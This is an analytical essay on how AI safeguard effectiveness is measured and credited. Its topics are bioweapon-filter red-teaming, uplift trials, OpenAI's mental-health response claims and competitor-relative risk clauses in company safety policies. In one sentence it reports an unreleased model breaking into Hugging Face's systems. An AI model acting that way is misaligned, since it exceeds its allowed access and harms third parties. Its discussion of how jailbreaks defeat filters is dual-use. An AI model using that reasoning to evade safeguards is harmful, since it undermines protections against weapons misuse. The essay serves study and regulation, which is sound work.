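In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system could attack its filters better than people. The company compared the system with the best entries from human testers, using eight questions and three generations of biological weapons filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers had taken weeks or months.

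This makes it easier for Anthropic to test each new filter thoroughly. But if attackers build similar tools, a filter that once took them weeks to get past may take a day or two, even though the filter hasn't changed. Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Attackers can also share what they find. A method that took one skilled person a month to discover may take the next person a minute to copy, so the attackers' success rate can rise suddenly, then fall once the developer notices and repairs the filter. If this happens three times a year and each repair takes ten days, the filter can be bypassed for 30 days, or about 8 percent of the year. Someone willing to wait can make all their requests on those days, so a yearly average would overstate how well the filter works against patient attackers, who may be the most dangerous.

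### When the filters were off

A filter can't block traffic that doesn't pass through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed that August. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological weapons filters for these conversations and stopped suspicious ones from being recorded. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them did little to screen them.

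Anthropic later had an AI model read every message these people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist. It raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low.

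Even the most careful test of the filter would not have revealed that 133 million exchanges never went through it. A regulator checking a filter's coverage would need to count traffic from contractors and staff as well as customers.

The episode also comes close to showing what happens without the filters. Nobody seems to have seriously misused the models, but that doesn't show that the filters are useless, because contractors hired to rate answers are not a random sample of users, let alone of people who want to build weapons. If one user in ten million were a serious attacker, a group of 50,000 would usually contain none.

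### From blocked prompts to completed harm

A filter's effect on harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how many get the answers they need, how much those answers help, and how many attacks succeed as a result.

Nobody has a reliable count of attempts. Anthropic (2026) has published cases of misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them biological, but it chose the most notable ones and says they aren't typical. A filter might also reduce the number of attempts by discouraging people who expect to be caught.

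Because people can try again, the share of people who get an answer can be higher than the share of prompts that succeed. If each prompt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, someone would have a better than even chance of getting an answer after 16 tries and about a 90 percent chance after 50. In practice the tries are not independent, and repeated attempts may get an account banned. Even so, a filter often makes answers slower and riskier to get rather than impossible to get.

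An answer that gets past a filter may also be worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one method that had defeated earlier filters, and to 32 percent with another. Attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less, and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

A blocked request sometimes still gets an answer. Fable 5 passes sensitive biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, according to SecurityWeek. In those cases, the filter's effect is the difference between the answer Fable 5 would have given and the one Opus 4.8 gives.

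An invented example shows how these steps weaken the effect. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack. Of those who get the answers they need, 5 percent succeed. Of those who don't, 2 percent still succeed by using books, websites or expert friends.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| People attempting an attack | 100 | 100 |
| People who get the answers they need | 80 | 20 |
| Expected number of successful attacks | 4.4 | 2.6 |

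The filter cuts the number of people who get the answers by 75 percent but the number of attacks by only 41 percent, because 2 attacks would happen even if the model didn't exist. The unfiltered model adds 2.4 attacks and the filtered one adds 0.6, so the filter removes 75 percent of the risk that the model adds. Both percentages are correct, and a developer would prefer to quote the higher one. If the people whom the filter stopped could get equally good answers from another company's model, the number of attacks would not fall at all.

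The filters can also reduce an attacker's chance of success by more than they reduce successful prompts. Sharma and colleagues imagine a process in which every step must succeed. They assume an attacker has a 95 percent chance of completing a step with a full answer and a 50 percent chance with a partial one. Their best tester got full answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that attackers facing the filters get full answers 60 percent of the time and partial ones otherwise. For a process with 50 steps, they estimate that the filters make success about 100,000 times less likely. For a process with five steps, the same assumptions make success only about three times less likely.

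The larger figure depends on treating an attacker's chance of getting a full answer as independent at each step. Suppose instead that 60 percent of attackers find a method that gets full answers at every step, while the other 40 percent get only partial answers throughout. The share of attackers getting full answers at each step is still 60 percent, but the filters now reduce the number of successes by just 40 percent. This second version may be more accurate for the attackers who matter most, since a universal jailbreak by definition keeps working. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and acknowledge that real steps depend on one another.

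### What uplift trials measure

Uplift is how much a person's ability to carry out a harmful task improves with access to a model. It limits what a filter can achieve, because a filter can remove only the help the model would have given.

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble a standard procedure in genetics. The tasks required steady hands and sterile technique as well as knowledge.

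The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial compared unfiltered models with the internet and didn't test the classifiers. A third group using the same models with the classifiers on would have shown how much of the uplift the classifiers removed.

The choice of comparison group matters as much here as it did for Tesla. A comparison group without internet access would have done worse, making the models look more dangerous and a filter on them more valuable. Internet access is the better baseline because a real attacker can use a search engine.

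Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times, according to the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). If that is a ratio of success rates, 142 people would succeed with a model for every 100 who succeed without one. Even a perfect filter would then prevent only 42 of the 142 successes, or about 30 percent. A filter that removed 95 percent of the uplift would prevent 28 percent.

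thezvi objects that a ratio of this size is not the main worry. Models may enable people to do things they could not otherwise do at all, and in that case there is no sensible ratio, because the baseline is close to zero. A filter could then prevent nearly all the harm. The same filter could therefore deserve very different credit for an easy task that many people can already do and a hard one that almost nobody can.

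Such trials also have trouble detecting effects on difficult tasks. With about 76 people in each group, a rise in the completion rate from 5 to 10 percent would mean about 8 successes instead of 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers can get more data by scoring each task separately, but then they must estimate how much success at one task contributes to completing the whole procedure.

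Tests on a computer are cheaper but further from the harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people with no scientific background on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience on longer coding tasks. Most of the 47 did only one task each. Such a study can show whether a model helps people find the right answer, but not whether they could then act on it in a laboratory. Improvements in test scores may be only partly realised in practice, like the predicted savings for a Michigan house.

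The results also go out of date quickly. By June 2026, Anthropic thought its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help even well-resourced attackers. If a new model doubles the uplift and the filter still removes 90 percent of it, the remaining uplift also doubles.

### Turning testers' effort into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer might build one for filters. The group includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Redwood Research, a non-profit.

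The evaluation measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards, instead of the share of prompts that succeed. Experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered, and paid testers try to get them answered despite the safeguards. The resulting curve shows how many hours of evasion it takes to get a given number of answers. The developer tests some safeguards separately. For example, a tester who would have been banned keeps the account, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one to the tester's total.

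A second step converts this time into risk:

Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × damage per successful attempt × average chance of success

The chance of success rises with the time an attacker spends, and evading the safeguards uses up some of that time. The developer calculates the expected harm with the protected model and subtracts the harm that would occur with no model at all. Most of the inputs come from experts:

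| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Tests, extended by extrapolation |
| Time lost to account bans | A separate test, plus expert judgement about illegal methods |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Number of requests an attacker makes per day | Expert judgement, using the same tests |
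| Chance of success with no model | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers keep trying | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, of whom 80 give up after 10 weeks and 20 after 50 weeks. Testers find that the safeguards add 40 weeks to work with the model that would otherwise take 10. The 80 people who give up early get almost nothing from the model, and the other 20 get only as far as they would have in 10 weeks without the safeguards.

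| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 50 weeks | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 5% | 1 |
| Unprotected model | 10% | 20% | 12 |
| Protected model | 0% | 10% | 2 |

The unprotected model adds 11 successes a year and the protected one adds 1, so the safeguards remove 91 percent of the added harm. But if someone publishes a method of bypassing the safeguards that takes almost no time to use, the protected model becomes as dangerous as the unprotected one, and total successes rise from 2 a year towards 12.

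Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, and want the developer to fix any serious weakness within a month. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak was discovered, because attackers still needed time to finish their work. A fix within a month would be soon enough in that case, but far too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days. Clymer and colleagues don't resolve that problem.

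The model covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed and that an AI model affects risk only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk, for example by hiring testers who are more skilled than the attackers. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

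### For and against putting a number on the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 report estimates the risk of a catastrophe caused by a new kind of biological weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives each capable group a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to make such a weapon. It gives each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19, and the resulting weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of being used in a given decade.

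Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The estimates thezvi quotes for the total risk per decade range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is what the same figures would give for ten groups. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, so a filter that halved the risk would change it by much less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

thezvi considers several of the figures too low. Large states have often tried to build such weapons, and dangerous material can escape by accident, so both the first and the last step may be more likely than Anthropic assumes. thezvi also thinks it is a mistake to treat the top of the range as a cautious estimate when the whole model could be wrong.

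These objections also support publishing numbers. If Anthropic had said only that the risk was low, critics could not have identified which step they disagreed with. A model can also show which inputs deserve more research. In the example above, suppose 50 of the 100 attackers persist for 50 weeks, instead of 20. The protected model then adds 2.5 successes a year instead of 1, although the testers' results are the same. A regulator might learn more from studying how long attackers persist than from another thousand hours of testing.

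A numerical model is least useful for risks that its designers didn't think of. Anthropic's February report was too optimistic partly because the company hadn't considered contractors as a route to the models, and better estimates of the other inputs would not have corrected that. Precise figures can also make guesses look like measurements, particularly when the developer chooses the experts.

The uncertainty matters less for estimating the percentage reduction in risk than for deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The number of attempts and the damage per attack affect the protected and unprotected models equally, so they cancel out of the percentage, as long as the safeguards don't change how many people try. In the example, the reduction is 91 percent whether there are 100 attempts a year or 10. Experts still have to judge how many attackers would persist, and the reduction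 falls to 80 percent if half of them do. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release also has to estimate the number of attempts and the damage per attack, because that decision depends on how much harm remains.

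## OpenAI's claim about mental health conversations

Anthropic relies on paid attackers to test its weapons filters because real attempts are rare. People in distress write to chatbots far more often, so a developer can also measure how its models respond to them in ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, had cut responses that fell short of the company's standards in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent.

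OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, in which someone becomes attached to ChatGPT at the expense of other relationships. A response falls short if, for example, it agrees with a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts.

### Live traffic, tests and clinicians

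OpenAI estimated the change in live traffic, used automated tests to score the model on difficult conversations, and asked clinicians to rate its responses. It published the test results as scores, but the table shows them as reductions in failures. For psychosis and mania, the score rose from 27 to 92 percent, so failures fell from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent.

| Subject | Live traffic | Test conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
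|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |
| Baseline | GPT-5, August 2025 version | GPT-5, August 2025 version | GPT-4o, an older model |

The headline range comes from live traffic, which is closest to what users experience. But OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates behind it, so a 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.035 percent. The figure for suicide and self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model.

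The test scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10 percent of conversations, but they share only half of those failures. In a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time, even though the two are equally good. OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

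The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found smaller reductions than OpenAI's automated graders did, even though they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. The August version of GPT-5 may have handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o did, or the clinicians may have judged responses differently from the automated graders.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another fairly often. Pairs of them reached the same verdict on 71 to 77 percent of responses, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. If the disagreement comes from random errors, it makes an improvement look smaller. Suppose an update cuts bad responses from 40 percent to 16 percent, a 60 percent reduction, and each clinician mislabels 15 percent of responses at random. Two clinicians would then agree about 75 percent of the time, but they would rate 43 percent of responses as bad before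 the update and 26 percent after it, a reduction of only 39 percent. If the clinicians instead disagree because they have different ideas of good care, there is no single correct figure.

### How OpenAI defined and found failures

OpenAI wrote the guides that define a good or bad response, and outside mental health experts reviewed them. The company used the same guides to train the model and to measure the result. A model trained this way should do better by those guides, but it may not improve on anything they leave out. The clinicians who rated the responses also came from the same network as those who had written ideal answers for OpenAI, so they were not fully independent.

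To measure failures in live traffic, OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations. It estimated that 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05 percent showed signs of suicidal thinking. At such low rates, even an accurate detector makes many mistakes. In a million messages, 100 might show signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, or about 1,000 messages, more than 90 percent of its alerts will be false.

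Missed conversations are a bigger problem for the claimed reduction, because a model may also respond badly to signs that the detector misses. Suppose there are 100 bad responses a week, 60 of them in conversations the detector finds. If an update cuts those 60 by 65 percent and doesn't affect the other 40, OpenAI would measure a 65 percent reduction when the true one is 39 percent. Clinicians could check for this by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, although they would need a very large sample to find many cases.

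### An earlier model as the baseline

When a developer compares a new model with one of its earlier models, the result can vary greatly depending on which earlier model it picks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm with ChatGPT models. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies in 9.9 percent of its messages.

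| Earlier model | Messages that broke policy | GPT-5.6 Sol compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 18.4% | 46% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 16.1% | 39% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 14.8% | 33% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.3% | Three times as high |

OpenAI chose the least favorable of these baselines, the June version the new model was replacing, and reported a statistically significant decline. It also said it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model on live users. The tests are deliberately harder than ordinary use, so both results may be right. But the live trial may have been too small to detect a change. OpenAI had acknowledged in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that such trials have wide margins of error.

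That addendum came out in November 2025, less than six weeks after OpenAI released the update behind the 65 to 80 percent claim. The new default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version but better than the August one in tests of mental health and emotional reliance. A regulator that had granted a year's credit in October would, by November, have been crediting a model that OpenAI was replacing.

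A regulator also cannot combine the reductions from successive announcements. OpenAI says that scores from different reports are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, tests and graders. It also expresses improvement in different ways. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%", without giving the starting level. Failures would have fallen by 75 percent if safe responses rose from 60 to 90 percent, but by only 12.5 percent if they rose from 20 to 30 percent.

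A developer that releases a poor model and then repairs it can also report a larger reduction than one that was careful from the start. To avoid rewarding this, a regulator could set the baseline in advance, for example as the company's best release from the previous year, and require the company to run the baseline and the new model on the same test.

### Failure rates and total failures

Even an accurate percentage may not show how many failures remain. If an update cuts a chatbot's failure rate in sensitive conversations by 70 percent while the number of those conversations doubles from 1 million to 2 million a year, the number of failures falls by only 40 percent.

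| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive conversations | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | +100% |
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.6% | −70% |
| Total failures | 20,000 | 12,000 | −40% |

If use had more than tripled, to above about 3.3 million conversations, total failures would have risen despite the better model.

A regulator concerned with public health should mainly want the total number of failures, because 12,000 may still need a response however much the rate has improved. But it would need the failure rate to compare companies, since a popular chatbot will usually have more failures than an obscure one. To credit the developer, it would also need to check for rebound, meaning growth in use caused by the update. The update prevented 28,000 failures if use would have doubled anyway, but only 8,000 if the update caused the growth. The regulator should ask for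 the number of conversations and the failure rate in both periods, from which it can calculate the other figures.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), it put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. If the share has stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

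### Outside tests in 2026

OpenAI worked with more than 80 mental health experts to develop MentalHealthBench, an open set of test conversations that outsiders can use to check the company's models. Other organisations have designed their own tests. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI systems from several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as role-play about suicide. These results support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but don't confirm the 65 to 80 percent figure.

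A test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI announced in August 2026, was less favourable. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" after testing more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but the institute received no parental alerts when its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

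Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Some of the 450 prompts may not have called for an alert, so the two alerts don't necessarily mean that the system missed 448 emergencies. But the test covers whether a warning reaches someone who can help, which the 2025 claim left out.

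### Better responses and better outcomes

OpenAI's figures and the outside tests mostly measure what a chatbot writes, which is only indirect evidence about harm, as with the tests of Anthropic's weapons filters. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi complains that OpenAI's mental health scores measure only whether a model broke the company's policies. A reply that gives a crisis line's number may meet that standard, but the user may not call. Other users may find the new replies cold and take their problems to another chatbot, a form of displacement.

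A randomised trial could link changes in a model to changes in users' mental health. OpenAI already tries new models on some users before releasing them to everyone. With users' consent, it could choose people who had recently shown signs of distress, give a random half of them the new model first, and survey both groups a month later. It should choose the participants before the change, because a new model might affect how people write and therefore whom the detector flags. If 40 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other reported suicidal thoughts, about 4,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. However, the most distressed people might be the least likely to answer the survey.

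Hospital records would avoid that problem but require a much larger trial. If 1 in 1,000 participants would normally need hospital treatment for self-harm within a month, and the new model reduced this by 10 percent, researchers would need about 1.5 million people in each group to detect the difference. ChatGPT has enough users, but many would object to linking their conversations to their medical records. A health agency could instead receive only a list of who had which model and return totals for each group. Releasing the model in random order over a short period would also be easier to justify than withholding a promising safeguard for months.

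### When authorities demanded proof

American consumer-protection authorities have dealt with performance figures from AI companies in two cases. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over this figure. According to the press release, investigators found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

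Such a low rate is hard to prove. If the rate is per summary, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. The result also depends on what counts as severe. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The company said the agreement concerned only how it reported errors, not the safety of its products, and that the industry had no common way to classify errors.

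Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, it must either define any metric it advertises and explain the calculation, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). OpenAI's announcement would meet part of this standard, because it identifies the baselines and discusses the difficulty of detection. But a method can be explained and still be inaccurate, and, as with NHTSA's Autosteer figure, finding an error may require the underlying records.

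The second case concerned Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and other venues. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing at a school. When officials made the system more sensitive, its false alarm rate reportedly reached 50 percent. Chatbots face a similar trade-off. A chatbot that treated every sad message as an emergency would miss few crises but annoy many users, so a regulator should ask for data on false alarms as well as missed crises.

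Evolv disputed the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It said the case concerned past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. The court order, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making performance claims unless it already has "Competent and Reliable Evidence" for them, which qualified people must have produced objectively using methods generally accepted in their profession.

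The order also let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers stayed. That suggests most were satisfied, but it is weak evidence of how well the scanners detect weapons, because a school may never learn about a weapon that its scanner missed.

Both cases ended in settlements, so neither established the product's true error rate. Under the standard in the Evolv order, a developer that advertised 65 percent fewer suicides would need evidence about suicides. It could avoid that harder test by advertising only 65 percent fewer bad responses, which would require evidence only about responses. A regulator deciding how much credit to give would therefore have to choose the outcome and require the developer to measure it.

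## Risk measured against competitors' models in company policies and AI law

OpenAI compared its new models with its own earlier ones. Several companies also compare their models with what competitors already offer, because a dangerous answer adds little risk if anyone can get the same answer elsewhere. The risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline is usually called marginal risk. Some company policies have used this measure to allow weaker safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

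The same reasoning can reduce the credit a safeguard deserves, since the people it turns away may get help from another chatbot.

### Baselines with and without modern AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

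Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks of some kind each year without modern AI, and each of ten successive models raises the number by 20 percent.

| Models released | Attacks per year | Increase over the previous level | Increase over no modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 249 | 20% | 149% |
| 10 | 619 | 20% | 519% |

The tenth model looks no worse than the first when each is measured against a post-AI baseline, which includes existing models, even though the ten together have multiplied the number of attacks by six. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using such a baseline could lead to this kind of exponential growth.

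Percentages are part of the problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the table, the first model adds 20 attacks a year and the tenth adds 103. A limit of 50 extra attacks per release would have stopped the seventh model. But ten models that each added 40 attacks would all pass and together add 400, which only a limit on the total would prevent.

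The post-AI baseline is still the right one for estimating what one company could prevent. If the first nine models will stay available whatever the tenth developer does, withholding the tenth prevents 103 attacks a year. A pre-AI baseline would put the figure at 519, including 416 that the earlier models had already made possible. But a government deciding whether the overall danger is tolerable needs to know about the 619 attacks.

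The figure of 103 also depends on the earlier models staying available. A company can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But users may later remove the model's protections by training it further, which can make the comparison outdated, so the framework recommends new evaluations after certain changes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* argues that a company should not justify an open release by comparing it with its own previous one, because each release would then make the next easier to justify.

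Pre-AI baselines are hard to estimate too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. Such baselines will probably get harder to estimate as fewer people work without AI. They also make less sense for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, because that risk didn't exist before AI.

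A possible compromise is to measure risk against the models available at a fixed date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a danger threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023. Such a baseline doesn't rise each time a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

### What the companies' policies allow

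Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Policy as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
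| OpenAI | Might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower security for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
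| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The first three policies explicitly allowed a company to weaken its protections. The other three affected whether a model counted as dangerous, which could have the same result. Meta's test is the most permissive if read literally. If two companies release equally capable models, and either model would let someone build the same weapon, the scenario would occur even if one of the models didn't exist, so neither is critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

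In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a broader statement that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless gave the revised policy a lower score for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, set four conditions for adjusting its requirements. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and establish that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

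The last condition limits a race to the bottom only if competitors adopt it too. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stops 50 percent. OpenAI could lower its filter's rate to 55 percent. If the competitor had the same rule, it could not then lower its own rate, because its filter would already be the weaker one. A competitor without such a rule could drop to 20 percent, and OpenAI could then drop to 25 percent.

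OpenAI's policy is likely to change. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The announcement came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after the company found that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the existing framework that September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

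### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and has amended the new one several times since. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2. The policy no longer includes the clause about lowering safeguards or the commitment that clause qualified. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

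Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. This description isn't quite accurate because the 2025 version contained the exception in the table.

The new policy has rules for arguing from marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must explain how its models' abilities and its safeguards compare with theirs, and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These rules make the argument easier to criticise,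 but Anthropic decides when they apply.

Some of the commitments have the opposite effect. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models if necessary. But a company rarely has strong evidence about all its competitors, so this commitment may seldom apply. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to be more cautious. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

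In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### The case for matching a weaker competitor

Williams and colleagues accept that the companies' reasoning is intuitively plausible. A safeguard costs money and may achieve little if users can easily switch to a competitor. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models needs about 20 percent more computing power. A competitor that doesn't pay for similar monitoring can charge less or train a larger model.

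Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This could be true, but it is hard to test, and every company can consider itself the careful one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies also consider the models they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

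Other industries rarely accept such an argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The closest parallel Williams and colleagues found is biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

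### Three things a company would have to verify

Before lowering a safeguard on these grounds, a company would need to establish three things, according to Williams and colleagues:

1. The competitor's model really has the dangerous ability. Companies have trouble establishing this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Published test results from competitors may be incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable.
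2. The competitor really lacks equivalent safeguards. Some protections are confidential, and others, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, may not be visible in the model's answers. Two companies can also achieve similar protection by different methods.
3. Weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means and predict how users will respond.

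None of the frameworks explains how a company would carry out these three steps. If it had an 80 percent chance of getting each step right, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right about half the time. Its errors may also tend to be in one direction, because commercial pressure gives it a reason to underestimate its competitors' safeguards.

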